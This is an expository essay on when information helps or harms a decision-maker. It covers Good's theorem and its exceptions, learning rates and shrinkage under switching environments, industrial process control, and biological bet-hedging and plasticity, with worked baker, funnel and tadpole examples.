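Some philosophers hold that an agent with little evidence should have a range of probabilities instead of one number. Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to such agents. In their example, ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, with ten marbles in each urn but the colors in unknown proportions. A fair coin picks the urn, and the bet again wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white.

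Before learning which urn the coin picked, the agent knows that the probability of black is one-half, because any excess of black in one urn is matched by a shortage in the other. The bet is worth 1. After learning that it is urn X, the agent has no idea how many black marbles the urn holds, so the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. The same happens with urn Y.

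Whether the agent should avoid the evidence depends on its decision rule. Under one rule, it takes the option whose worst expected payoff is highest, so after learning the urn it would decline the bet and get 0. If it foresees this, it will pay anything up to 1 to stay ignorant. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if, under every probability in the agent's range, some other option has a higher expected payoff. Good's theorem holds for each of those probabilities on its own, so under none of them is ignorance better than everything that learning might lead to. This rule therefore always permits looking at the evidence, though it may also permit avoiding it.

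They accept that result as the best available, arguing that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities would always forbid paying to avoid free evidence. An opponent could reply that the problem counts against imprecise probabilities. Either way, the agent loses the bet's value of 1 because it gives up the bet after learning which urn the coin picked. A fixed policy of taking the bet regardless of which urn the coin picks would still be worth 1.

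### Mistaking one's own evidence

The last condition fails when an agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. Ye describes an example that the philosophers Ahmed and Salow based on a case of Williamson's. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points to position 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. From a distance, an observer can tell only that the hand is at its true position or at one of the two beside it. The observer may bet that the position is even or that it is odd, winning 40 cents if right and losing 60 if wrong. Without looking, the observer should decline both bets.

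If the hand is at 1, looking narrows its position to 4, 1 or 2. Two of the three are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, with a loss of 60 cents each time. The example depends on the observer not knowing exactly which three positions remain, because an observer who knew could work out that the hand was at the middle one.

Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, gives a case where the evidence is less strange. Someone about to look at and smell a wall is 99% confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. Das assumes that when a sense works, the fact it reveals becomes part of the person's evidence, and that when it fails, the person gets no evidence from it but can't tell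 that it has failed.

If both senses work, confidence rises to 100%. If the wall is white, the sense of smell still reveals that it is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood and raises confidence to about 99.5%. The same happens, with the senses reversed, if the wood is ordinary. So the person can predict that looking and smelling will raise their confidence whatever the truth is. Suppose they can choose between a guaranteed payment of 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. Before the inspection, the bet is worth 0.99, so the guaranteed payment is better. Afterwards, they will always prefer the bet. By their present standards, they should therefore choose before entering the room. Das proves that whenever an inquiry is certain to raise an agent's confidence in something, there is some decision the agent should make before the inquiry.

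The harm is small, a quarter of one per cent of the prize, but the example is hard to dismiss. One reply is that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood in all three cases. If a person's evidence is only how things seem, the inspection teaches them nothing, so their confidence stays at 99% and they take the certain payment. Das answers that anyone who reasons this way needs some prior reason to dismiss illusions, or they will never learn anything about the world outside their own experience. This objection is serious in the theory of knowledge, but it matters less to an engineer designing a sensor, who can test how often the sensor gives false readings and treat each reading as a cue with that error rate.

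### Having information and responding to it

Ye's general reply to these cases starts from the plans an agent could follow. Without a forecast, a person can plan only to take an umbrella or to leave it at home. A forecast keeps both plans available and adds plans that depend on what it predicts. Improving the forecast doesn't remove any plans either, because someone with a 90% reliable forecast can reproduce everything that an 80% reliable one allows by reversing the forecast at random one time in eight. Ye proves that more informative evidence always makes at least as many plans available, even if the agent is unsure what its evidence is.

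Having more plans to choose from can't hurt an agent that picks the best one in advance and sticks to it. In the clock example, suppose that 80% of the time the observer can correctly identify which three positions are left open. Betting in line with that evidence loses 40 cents on average, but a plan made before looking to always bet against it gains 20 cents on average. The look was valuable, and the observer lost money by following the wrong plan. Likewise, the baker who fears getting carried away could write down "102 loaves if busy, 98 if slow" before the neighbour arrives.

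Whether a rational agent would stick to its plan is disputed. Many decision theorists think an agent should act on its preferences at the time and plan around what it will later want, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Ye takes no side and claims only that more evidence is always better for an agent that is sure it will keep to its plan. So when the information is free and nobody else reacts to it, the loss comes from a bad response, or from a set of responses too narrow to include a good one. For example, a baker who hears a 60% tip and has to obey it in full, with no option to ignore it or make a small change, loses 160 by hearing it.

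Keeping to a plan doesn't help an agent whose beliefs were wrong when it made the plan. A baker who wrongly believes the tip is 90% reliable will plan to move 8 loaves, keep to the plan and lose 132 a day on average. This baker needs a better estimate of the tip's reliability.

### Learning how reliable the cue is

An agent that is unsure of the reliability r can treat it as one more unknown. For a single decision under squared loss, only its average belief about r matters. A baker who thinks every reliability between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely should act as if r were 0.75 and move 5 loaves. The loss averaged over those reliabilities is 75, compared with 100 for the middle policy. But if this particular neighbour is right only 60% of the time, the loss is 105. The theorem holds on average over the worlds the baker considers possible, so using the information can still hurt in the actual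 one.

Keeping a record of past tips helps, though more slowly than one might expect. Suppose the baker checks n tips against what happened and uses the fraction that were right as the estimate of r. The estimate is right on average, but its random error adds to the loss, which becomes

4r(1 − r)d² × (1 + 1/n)

This is lower than d² only if n is greater than (1 − m²)/m². For a tip that is 75% reliable, the baker needs more than 3 past tips. For a 60% tip the baker needs more than 24, and for a 55% tip more than 99. A baker who rules out tips worse than chance will need somewhat fewer. Weak cues therefore most need checking, but their reliability also takes longest to learn. While building the record, the baker can listen every morning, write down the tip and still bake 100 loaves. Listening does no harm here because the baker isn't yet responding to the tips.

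So an agent that must learn the reliability escapes the problem in time if it eventually finds out what the true state was and the reliability stays the same for long enough. If the neighbour's view of the station changes every few weeks, older tips are no longer a guide to how good the new ones are. A baker who can use only the last 20 tips, and estimates a 60% reliability from them in this way, has an expected loss of 100.8, slightly worse than never responding.

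## How fast should an agent learn when the world keeps switching?

Without a neighbour's tips, the baker must judge from past sales whether business is in a busy or slow spell. The simplest way is to carry an estimate from day to day and move it by a fraction α of each error, as people did in the demand-forecasting experiments. As before, each reading is the state plus noise of variance σ², and everything is measured from the middle policy. The agent uses the new estimate as its action for the next step, and the state switches with probability s before that step. Here α is constant, though a learner could adjust it as circumstances change.

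### Noise and lag

Applying the rule repeatedly makes the estimate a weighted sum of all past readings, with weight α on the latest, αβ on the one before, αβ² on the one before that, and so on, where β = 1 − α. The covariance rule gives the loss from any response a as Var(x) + Var(a) − 2Cov(x, a), so the derivation needs only the estimate's variance and its covariance with the next state.

The next state has a correlation of ρ with the state behind the latest reading, ρ² with the state before that, and so on. The noise has no correlation with any state. The covariance is therefore

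d²(αρ + αβρ² + αβ²ρ³ + …) = αρd²/(1 − βρ)

The variance has two sources. The noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the others, so its squared weights simply add up, to α²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = α/(2 − α). Neighbouring states tend to agree, which increases their share of the variance by a factor of (1 + βρ)/(1 − βρ). Putting the pieces together, the loss is

d² − 2αρd²/(1 − βρ) + [α/(2 − α)]·[σ² + d²(1 + βρ)/(1 − βρ)]

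Collecting the terms in σ² and those in d² gives a more useful form:

ασ²/(2 − α) + 4sd²/[(2 − α)(1 − βρ)]

The first term is the error from noise, which rises from 0 at α = 0 to σ² at α = 1. The second is lag, the error the agent makes because its estimate still reflects earlier states. At α = 0 the agent never learns, and its lag term is d², the loss of the middle policy. At α = 1 the lag term is 4sd², so the total is σ² + 4sd², the same as for fully trusting yesterday's reading.

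Chen and Elsayed (2002), in *Design and Performance Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Mean Estimate*, derived the same formula for factories. Engineers call this running estimate an exponentially weighted moving average. In the paper's model, the average output of a process jumps to a new random value with probability p at each step. With only two possible values, half of the new draws would repeat the old value, so p = 2s. The values can follow any distribution with variance d², so the formula isn't limited to a world with two states.

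### When no learning rate helps

A learner beats the middle policy if its loss is below d². Subtracting d² from the loss and dividing by α turns this into

σ²/d² < (3ρ − 1 − αρ)/(1 − ρ + αρ)

The right side falls as α rises, so if any learning rate can win, a very small one can. Letting α shrink towards 0 gives (3ρ − 1)/(1 − ρ), and substituting ρ = 1 − 2s gives the condition for some positive learning rate to beat the middle policy:

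σ²/d² < 1/s − 3

A state lasts 1/s steps on average, so the noise variance, in units of d², must be less than that average minus three.

| Switching rate s | Average steps in a state | Noise variance must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 97d² |
| 0.05 | 20 | 17d² |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7d² |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2d² |
| 0.25 | 4 | d² |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0 |

When s is 1/3 or more, no learning rate helps, even with perfect observation. The best learning rate that selection could produce in an animal using this rule in such an environment would be zero.

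Yet at s = 1/3, the latest perfect reading still matches the next state two times in three. An agent that moved a third of the way from the middle policy toward that reading would lose 0.89d², less than the middle policy loses. The learner can't do this, because its rule puts all the weight on past readings and none on the middle policy.

### Shrinking a fast learner

Suppose s = 0.1 and σ² = 4d². A state lasts ten steps on average and the noise in a reading has a standard deviation of 2d, so a single reading reveals little. The noise variance is still below the limit of 7d², so a slow enough learner should do better than averaging. In the table, losses are in units of d² and rounded. The last two columns show what happens if the agent multiplies its estimate by the best constant before acting on it.

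| Learning rate α | Noise | Lag | Loss | Best multiplier | Loss after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 4.40 | 0.16 | 0.87 |

Without shrinkage, slow learning looks best. The ideal rate is about 0.07, but even that only reduces the loss to 0.95. The learner at α = 0.3 does 24% worse than the middle policy, so it appears to learn too fast.

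But the slow learner does well mainly because it resembles the middle policy. At α = 0.05, more than half the weight is on readings over 13 steps old, and by then the state has usually switched at least once. The estimate mixes readings from both states, so it stays fairly close to zero. At α = 0.3, about half the weight is on the last two readings. This estimate follows the state much more closely but swings too widely. Multiplying it by 0.41 keeps most of the information while removing most of the noise, and the loss falls to 0.78, well below the shrunken slow learner's 0.90. Even an agent that uses only the latest reading, multiplied by 0.16, does better than the shrunken slow learner.

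The fast learner therefore learns at close to the ideal speed but relies too heavily on its estimate. Once shrinkage is allowed, the best learning rate rises from 0.07 to about 0.33. In the plain rule, α sets both how quickly the agent forgets and how strongly it reacts to each reading, so the agent can reduce noise only by accepting more lag.

With shrinkage, α sets how quickly old readings fade, and a separate multiplier sets how far forecasts move from the middle policy. At α = 0.3 with the best multiplier, 0.41, each new forecast is 70% of the old forecast plus 12% of the latest reading, and the remaining 18% of the weight goes to the middle policy. By the factor-of-two rule, any multiplier below 0.82, twice the best value, beats the middle policy. Unshrunk learners in effect use a multiplier of 1. By the same rule, they beat the middle policy at α = 0.05, where 1 is less than twice the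 best multiplier, match it at α = 0.15, where 1 is exactly twice the best, and do worse at α = 0.3, where 1 is more than twice the best.

Data from a working factory show a similar pattern. Chen and Elsayed analysed 175 measurements of oxide-layer thickness from a Taiwanese semiconductor plant. They estimated that the average thickness jumped about once every four runs, by slightly less than the random variation between runs, and calculated that the best learning rate, α, was 0.225. By their formula, a controller with that rate would remove about 16% of the variance that the jumps cause. The best combination of learning rate and shrinkage would remove about 31%.

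Finding out how often the world switches also takes data. Chen and Elsayed found a significant correlation between successive runs only when they used all 175 measurements, not in a sample of 30. They say that if jumps came once in a hundred runs, it would take at least several hundred measurements to detect any.

### The exact update for two hidden states

A learner that multiplies its estimate by a constant doesn't use the fact that the state can only be +d or −d. An agent that knows this, along with s and the noise distribution, can calculate the exact probability of each state. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) sets out the calculation for decisions between two alternatives.

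Let p be the probability the agent gives to +d after its latest reading. Before the next reading the state may switch, so the probability becomes

q = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

The next reading, y, then changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

new odds of +d = [q/(1 − q)] × [f₊(y)/f₋(y)]

Here f₊(y) is the probability density of the reading if the state is +d, and f₋(y) is the density if it is −d. If the noise is normally distributed, their ratio is exp(2dy/σ²). The best action for the coming step is again the probability-weighted average of the two states, which is

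(2q − 1)d = ρ(2p − 1)d

This forecast moves back towards the middle at every step, because the possibility of a switch multiplies it by ρ. At s = 0.1, an agent that was certain of +d and then got no more readings would forecast 0.8d for the next step, then 0.64d, then 0.51d. At s = 0.5, it would return immediately to the middle policy, because the past would give it no information about the next step.

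Weak evidence has much the same effect. If readings are noisy, f₊ and f₋ are nearly equal for any reading, so each reading barely changes the odds and can't keep the forecast away from zero for long. With σ = 2d and s = 0.1, an agent that starts at even odds and gets a reading of exactly +d raises the probability of +d to 62%, and its next forecast is only 0.2d.

The exact agent's forecast also has a limit, however much evidence it has gathered. Glaze and colleagues show that the odds before each new reading can never exceed (1 − s)/s, or nine to one at s = 0.1, so the agent never forecasts more than 0.8d. A constant learning rate imposes no such limit. A stray reading of 5d moves an unshrunk learner at α = 0.3 from 0 to 1.5d, further out than either state, while the exact agent moves to 0.68d.

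The ceiling makes it easier to notice a switch. If an agent wrongly assumes that the state never changes, then after twenty readings of +d it needs twenty readings of −d to return to even odds, because it doesn't discount old evidence. An agent that correctly assumes s = 0.1 will favour −d after three. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) points out that an ideal observer's probability can still grow high enough to identify the state, unless switching is fast or the readings are very noisy. In those conditions the exact forecast stays close to the middle policy.

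If the agent's model is correct, no rule using the same readings can have a lower average squared loss than the exact update, but the improvement over simpler rules may be small. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) shows that a learner that discounts old evidence at a constant rate only approximates the ideal one, which discounts strong beliefs faster than weak ones. Glaze and colleagues find that this approximation is good when evidence is weak, as it is in the worked example. When evidence is strong, adding it up without discounting until the total reaches a ceiling is a better approximation. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) reviews this work and reports that linear approximations perform almost identically to the exact rule.

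People can do something like this calculation, though imperfectly. In one of Glaze and colleagues' tasks, a star appeared on a screen and participants judged which of two triangles had produced it. The probability that the source switched varied between blocks of trials, from 0.05 to 0.95, and nobody told the participants what it was. The switching rates implied by their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with the true rates. A version of the exact model that let the assumed rate vary between blocks also explained their choices better than one that kept it fixed. Kilpatrick and colleagues caution that such behaviour doesn't prove that people use the exact rule, because linear rules perform so similarly.

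### Deming's funnel and the engineers' reply

Deming's funnel is the limiting case in which there is no change to follow. If the right position for the funnel never moves, d is 0 and the lag term disappears, so everything the operator learns from a miss is noise. The marble's own scatter adds σ² to every drop. An operator who corrects a fraction α of each miss therefore has a mean squared miss of

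σ² + ασ²/(2 − α) = 2σ²/(2 − α)

Correcting all of each miss (α = 1) doubles the variance, as Deming demonstrated. Correcting half increases it by a third, and correcting a tenth increases it by only about 5%.

Pyzdek, in *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, describes two kinds of tampering from Deming's funnel experiment that are worse than full correction. In the first, the operator places the funnel opposite the last marble, at the same distance from the target, regardless of where the funnel was before. In the second, the operator places the funnel over the last marble. Under either rule, each drop adds its own scatter to all the earlier scatter, so the variance grows without limit. Pyzdek compares the second rule to a workplace where a master trains a few people, who train others, and so on.

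*EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* reports that long before Deming's experiment, managers at a Western Electric plant had noticed that adjusting their processes often made matters worse. Their request for help led Walter Shewhart to develop the control chart, which signals when a process has probably changed. The article confirms Deming's claim for a stable process, but adds that the averages of many industrial processes shift and drift.

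This was control engineers' main reply to Deming. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) accepted that active control can increase variance but argued that this is uncommon in the continuous process industries, which had used such control with excellent results for decades.

Suppose the right position for the funnel takes a random step before each drop, and the steps have a standard deviation a tenth of the marble's scatter, σ. If the operator never moves the funnel, the variance of the misses reaches 2σ² after 100 drops and keeps growing. Correcting fully for every miss holds it at 2.01σ², and correcting about a tenth of each miss holds it at 1.1σ². A small correction therefore does little harm if the process is stable and helps a lot if it drifts, so it is a sensible choice for an operator who doesn't know which is the case.

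Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992), in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, applied this reasoning at a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin in batches. Operators adjusted the amount of catalyst to keep the resin's viscosity near a target of 100 units. Material left in the reactor and recycled solvents made one batch resemble the next, so past errors helped to predict future ones. In data from 106 batches, the typical error (root mean square) was 4.15 units under skilled operators. Vander Wiel and colleagues calculated that it would have been 6.00 if nobody had adjusted the catalyst and 2.96 under their own rule. After the plant adopted the rule and added a monitoring chart, the standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35%. Other engineering work took place at the same time, so the rule may not account for the whole drop.

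Their rule shrinks its forecasts toward the plant's usual setting. To predict the next batch's deviation, it gives about 20% of the weight to the old forecast, 60% to the latest deviation, and 20% to the usual setting. Reacting this strongly to the latest deviation suits a process in which measurement error is small compared with the drift. The team also estimated from plant data that an extra gallon of catalyst raised viscosity by between 1.1 and 1.5 units. The plant's rule of thumb put the increase at 0.75 units, so an operator who relied on it would have overcorrected.

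Shrinkage has a drawback if the middle moves. When a new batch of raw material permanently changes the viscosity, the rule keeps pulling the catalyst back towards a setting that is no longer right, and about 26% of the change remains uncorrected. Engineers often remove this pull so that the controller eventually corrects the whole error, which turns it into an unshrunk learner. But if the process never shifts permanently, this makes its errors larger than necessary. Vander Wiel and colleagues kept the pull and relied on the monitoring chart to detect permanent shifts, which led them to a faulty catalyst valve, among other problems. Kramer and Box (1992) use simple examples in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* to show that the best way to adjust a process depends on the kind of disturbance affecting it.

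### When the agent sees only what it chooses

The learner so far gets a reading at every step whatever it does, but an animal choosing between two feeding sites learns only about the one it visits. In *Simple learning rules to cope with changing environments*, Groß, Houston and colleagues (2008) simulated this problem with two options, each with a reward probability that changed at random between 0 and 1. The agent updated its estimate for the option it chose, using a constant learning rate, and left the other estimate unchanged. Under one rule, the agent always chose the option with the higher estimate. Under another, it chose each option with a probability proportional to that option's estimate.

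An agent that always picks the same option is rewarded half the time on average. One that knows the current probabilities is rewarded 64% of the time if switching carries no penalty. Both learning rules fell between these limits over short runs and did best over about 20 to 200 trials, depending on how fast the environment changed. Over longer runs their advantage faded, and in most circumstances they eventually did no better than an agent with no information.

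They didn't end up worse, as a learner that doesn't shrink its estimates can under squared loss. This problem has no middle option that would do better, and choosing at random does as well on average as always choosing the same option, unless switching uses energy.

The decline happens mainly because an agent that always picks the option with the higher estimate eventually stops switching, however good the other option has become. Noise and lag contribute little. The agent leaves an option only when that option's estimate drops below the other one, and the abandoned estimate doesn't change while the agent picks the other option. The lower of the two estimates can therefore fall but never rise. At a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that has just had a reward needs at least 44 failures in a row before it switches if the lower estimate is 0.001, and at least 197 if it is one ten-billionth.

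Groß and colleagues argue that this could matter to real animals, since one that made a decision every six seconds would make over 7,000 in twelve hours. Their remedy is to let the estimate for a neglected option drift slowly up towards 1, so that the agent eventually tries it again. With this change, the rules kept their advantage for as long as a billion trials, and the best rate of drift was higher when the environment changed faster. Occasional random switches worked less well, probably because they ignored recent results. The exact two-state update also lets old evidence fade, but its estimate returns to the average, while these estimates rise above the average so that the agent tries the neglected option again.

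Surprisingly, in the simulations, the best learning rate for the rule that chooses in proportion to its estimates was close to 1 over short runs, even when each option changed only once in a hundred trials on average. A low rate would have estimated the reward probabilities more accurately, but the agent would have divided its choices between a good option and a mediocre one. A high rate exaggerates the difference between them, so the agent nearly always takes the one that looks better. At rates that high, both rules amount to choosing the option with fewer failures since its last success, which an animal could do by counting.

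## When is a middle policy any good?

A middle policy does well under squared loss. When customers want 110 loaves, a baker who makes 100 has a loss of 100, while one who makes 90 has a loss of 400. If a perfect match scores 1 and the wrong extreme scores 0, the middle policy therefore scores 0.75 in either state. Under many other payoffs, it does worse. For example, if the baker also has a van and only one of two markets is open each day, a van parked halfway between them sells nothing.

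Let m be the share of the full payoff that the middle policy earns. An agent that fully trusts a two-valued cue gets 1 when the cue is right and 0 when it is wrong, so on average it earns r, the cue's reliability. An agent that always commits to the more common state earns p, the frequency of that state. The middle policy beats both only if m is greater than r and p. Under squared loss, m is three-quarters, which is why the reliability threshold is also three-quarters.

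| How the loss grows with the size of a miss | Share m earned by the middle policy |
|---|---|
| As its square | 0.75 |
| In proportion to it | 0.5 |
| As its square root | 0.29 |
| Any miss loses everything | 0 |

For the van, m is 0, so the baker should always choose a market. As in Godfrey-Smith's basic model, the baker should go to the market that opens more often, unless tips are right more often than that market is open. In that case, the baker should follow the tips.

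The shape of the payoff also determines whether shrinkage helps. If the loss is proportional to the miss, a baker with a tip that is right 60% of the time should move the full 10 loaves, because each extra loaf in the direction of the tip reduces the loss by one unit when the tip is right and raises it by one unit when it is wrong. Under squared loss, the baker should stop partway, because the last few loaves do more harm when the tip is wrong than good when it is right.

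### Levins's fitness sets

The biologist Richard Levins graphed this problem in 1962 and developed the approach in a 1968 book. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) gives a short version. Each phenotype, or set of observable traits, is a point whose horizontal position is its fitness (roughly, its expected number of surviving offspring) in environment 1 and whose vertical position is its fitness in environment 2. The points for all attainable phenotypes make up the fitness set.

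Suppose one specialist has fitness 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, and another has the reverse. The straight line between them passes through (0.5, 0.5). If a generalist can reach (0.75, 0.75), the edge of the set bulges beyond the line, and the generalist beats either specialist when the environments are equally common. If the best generalist reaches only (0.3, 0.3), the edge bends inward and the specialists do better. A population that contains both specialists has an average fitness on the line, so a mixture can reach fitness values that no single type can only where the edge bends inward.

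When the fitness set bends inward, the best policy depends on how payoffs combine. If each individual meets many patches of both environments, its payoffs add up, and selection favours the specialist for the more common environment. If the environment changes from one generation to the next, payoffs multiply, and a mixture of specialists can do best. Levins acknowledged that the 1962 paper had used the additive formula for all variation in space, including cases where each individual lives in only one environment.

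Levins wanted conclusions that didn't depend on one model's simplifications, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Two more models, one with a continuous range of environments and one with explicit genetics, also predicted that uncertain environments would favour broader populations. The models predict only the direction of the effect, because Levins deliberately gave up numerical precision for generality.

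Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, show that one problem can include both shapes. In their model, frogs lay eggs in temporary ponds. A tadpole that takes longer to become a frog grows larger, but it dies if the pond dries up first. Waiting until day 32 raises fitness in both wet and dry years. After that, waiting longer helps in wet years and hurts in dry ones. Between days 32 and 34 the edge bulges outward, so a single compromise can be best. Between days 34 and 48 it bends inward, so if the best single age falls in that range, a lineage does better by producing some tadpoles that change at 34 days and others that change at 48.

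### How far apart the states are

Levins found that the edge bulges outward when two environments are similar compared with what one phenotype can tolerate, and bends inward as they move apart. A bell-shaped fitness curve gives an exact version of this. Let fitness be 1 at the best action and fall with the size of a miss as

fitness = exp(−miss²/2ω²)

where ω measures tolerance. With the best actions at +d and −d, the whole edge bulges outward if d is no more than ω. Beyond that, a dent appears in the middle.

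| Distance d | Fitness of the middle policy | Average fitness of one extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5ω | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| ω | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 1.5ω | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 2ω | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Near its peak, the bell curve behaves like squared loss, so a small mismatch does little harm and a compromise works well. Further out, the curve flattens. An organism that is already badly matched loses little more by being completely mismatched, so it does better on average by matching one state well. The middle policy falls behind once d exceeds about 1.1ω. A compromise can therefore work well between mild and cool summers but poorly between drought and flood.

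Changing the trade-off can also make the best strategy jump suddenly. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag* studies microbes that trade fast growth against a short delay before growth begins. It finds that the curvature of this trade-off determines whether one generalist or a mixture of types does best. When the mixture becomes better, its best types are extreme specialists from the start, rather than types that gradually diverge from the generalist.

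### When growth multiplies

The table's figures for one extreme are averages, which are the right measure when payoffs add up, as when a baker makes up for a bad day with a good one. But a lineage (an organism and its descendants) grows by multiplication, so if a drought kills nine-tenths of it, all later growth starts from the tenth that survived.

Suppose every member of a lineage follows the same cue, with a reliability of 0.8. The lineage triples in each generation when the cue is right and shrinks to a tenth of its size when the cue is wrong. A second lineage follows a middle policy and always multiplies by 1.6. The first has the higher arithmetic mean:

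0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.42

But its long-run growth per generation is the geometric mean:

3^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 ≈ 1.52

In a typical ten generations, with eight correct cues and two wrong ones, the cue-followers multiply by about 66 and the middle policy by 110. Averaged over many lineages, however, the cue-followers multiply by nearly 6,900. About 11% of their lineages get ten correct cues in a row and multiply by 59,049, and these account for 92% of the average. Given enough generations, nearly all cue-following lineages end up behind the middle policy.

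With these payoffs, following the cue has the higher arithmetic mean once reliability exceeds 52%, but it gives faster long-run growth only above 82%. A cue that is 80% reliable is still useful, and as with the baker's tip, the harm comes from responding to it too strongly. If 62% of a lineage's members follow the cue and the rest keep to the middle policy, the lineage multiplies by about 1.90 a generation, faster than one whose members all do the same thing.

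Squared loss also applies again when fitness multiplies over generations. The logarithm of the bell curve is −miss²/2ω², so long-run growth depends on the average squared miss. If the states are equally common, a lineage of middle phenotypes will outgrow one of either specialist, however far apart the states are. At d = 2ω, the middle phenotype's long-run fitness is 0.14 and a specialist's is 0.02, even though the specialist's average fitness is 0.50.

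### Errors that everyone makes together

*Bet-hedging via dispersal aids the evolution of plastic responses to unreliable cues* (Draghi, 2023) uses this bell curve to study when plasticity can replace a "mediocre generalist". Since the logarithm of fitness is a squared loss, a full response has to be right more than three-quarters of the time to beat the generalist, the same threshold as the baker's. This result assumes that a misleading cue misleads the whole generation. If individuals err independently, a large lineage always contains some that are right, and it grows at close to the arithmetic mean fitness. In the earlier example, it would multiply by about 2.42 every generation and easily beat the middle policy.

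On Draghi's curve, the threshold with independent errors falls as the states get further apart, from about 0.70 at d = 0.5ω to 0.54 at d = ω. By 1.5ω, any informative cue is worth following. Butterflies provide examples of both kinds of error. In some species, butterflies that develop in cooler parts of the year grow darker wings, which keep them warm. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2013), in *When Unreliable Cues Are Good Enough*, point out that day length is the same for all of them, so if it sets wing colour, the whole generation will have wings too light for an unseasonably cool summer. The temperature around a pupa also depends on where the pupa is, so if temperature is the cue, some errors affect only one individual.

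Shared errors can stop plasticity from getting started. Draghi imagines an environment in which the best phenotype depends on which of two signals is larger. Each signal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An organism that senses only the first signal does best by responding to whether that signal is above or below a half. It will be right 75% of the time, however precisely it measures the signal, and will do no better than the mediocre generalist. A mutant that sensed both would do far better, but it may never appear if selection doesn't first favour sensing one.

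Plasticity evolves more easily when the response is graded, because an organism can start by responding weakly to a poor cue. Dispersal also helps, because one misleading cue doesn't harm all relatives when they live in places with different conditions. In Draghi's simulations, dispersal made plasticity evolve faster and made populations less likely to lose it after cues became less reliable.

### Bet-hedging

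A lineage can also protect itself by bet-hedging, which here means producing members that take different fixed actions. Some biologists call the middle policy conservative bet-hedging, as *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* does. Both strategies make a lineage's growth vary less, but under bet-hedging some members do well in each generation while others do badly or die.

On the bell curve, a lineage split evenly between the two extremes has the same average fitness in every generation, so its long-run growth equals the figure for one extreme in the table. At d = 2ω this is 0.50, compared with 0.14 for the middle policy. The even split grows faster than the middle policy when d exceeds about 1.1ω. A single agent can't get this benefit by tossing a coin, because it has no relatives who took the other action. If its losses multiply, one bad toss destroys most of what it has.

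Desert plants that live for one year are the standard example. Only some of a plant's seeds germinate in a given year, while the rest stay dormant. The biologist Dan Cohen showed in 1966 that if no seedling survives a drought, the best fraction to germinate equals the fraction of good years. If there is a drought in one year out of five, about 80% of the seeds should germinate.

Bet-hedging and plasticity can work together. In an example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues' 2013 paper, drought follows 20% of rainy germination seasons and 60% of poor ones. If all the seeds get the same cue, the best strategy is for 80% to germinate in a rainy season and 40% in a poor one. The lineage still needs to hedge because rainfall only partly predicts drought.

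Now suppose that rainfall is patchy, so that 80% of seeds get good rain in a rainy season and 40% do in a poor one. If every seed that gets good rain germinates and no other seed does, the same fractions of the lineage's seeds germinate as before. Each seed responds fully to a cue that is often wrong, and only two-thirds of the seeds that germinate escape drought. The lineage loses nothing, because the patchy rain divides its seeds between germination and dormancy. Whether an individual is wrong to respond to a weak cue can therefore depend on what its relatives are doing.

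### Generalists, specialists and switching

Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2018), in *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments*, calculate where each strategy gives the fastest long-run growth. They start with an environment that has two states and no memory, so each generation's state is independent of the last. In one example, the first specialist has a growth factor of 1 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. The second has 0.3 and 1, and a generalist has 0.8 and 0.7. Their formula for long-run growth puts the boundaries at these frequencies:

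| How often state 1 occurs | Best population |
|---|---|
| Under 15% | Only the second specialist |
| 15% to 41% | The second specialist and the generalist |
| 41% to 74% | Only the generalist |
| 74% to 93% | The generalist and the first specialist |
| Over 93% | Only the first specialist |

A good generalist does best across the middle of the range of state frequencies. Without a good generalist, the best policy is either a single specialist or a mixture of the two. If each specialist grows w times as fast as the other in the state that doesn't suit it, the mixture is best when the rarer state occurs in more than w/(1 + w) of generations. That threshold is a third at w = 0.5 and about 47% at w = 0.9, when choosing the wrong type does little harm.

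Persistence makes mixtures better in more cases. Mayer and colleagues assume that offspring can switch type at random but may also be more likely to keep their parent's type. After several generations in state 1, the type suited to it has become common because it has been reproducing faster, and state 1 is also likely to continue. The population's make-up therefore tracks the state, even though no individual responds to a cue. For two equally specialised types, switching is better than a single type when the rarer state's frequency exceeds

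(w − ρ)/[(1 + w)(1 − ρ)]

where ρ is the persistence. At w = 0.5, the minimum frequency falls from 33% with no persistence to 22% at ρ = 0.25. It reaches zero at ρ = 0.5, which for equally common states means that each lasts four generations on average.

A middle policy suits an environment that changes too quickly for a population to follow. When states last much longer than the population takes to settle into each one, switching always does better, even if selection is weak. The best switching rates then equal the environment's own, and the best types are highly specialised. In the numerical results, even a generalist that would be the best single type in a memoryless environment becomes rare once states persist for long.

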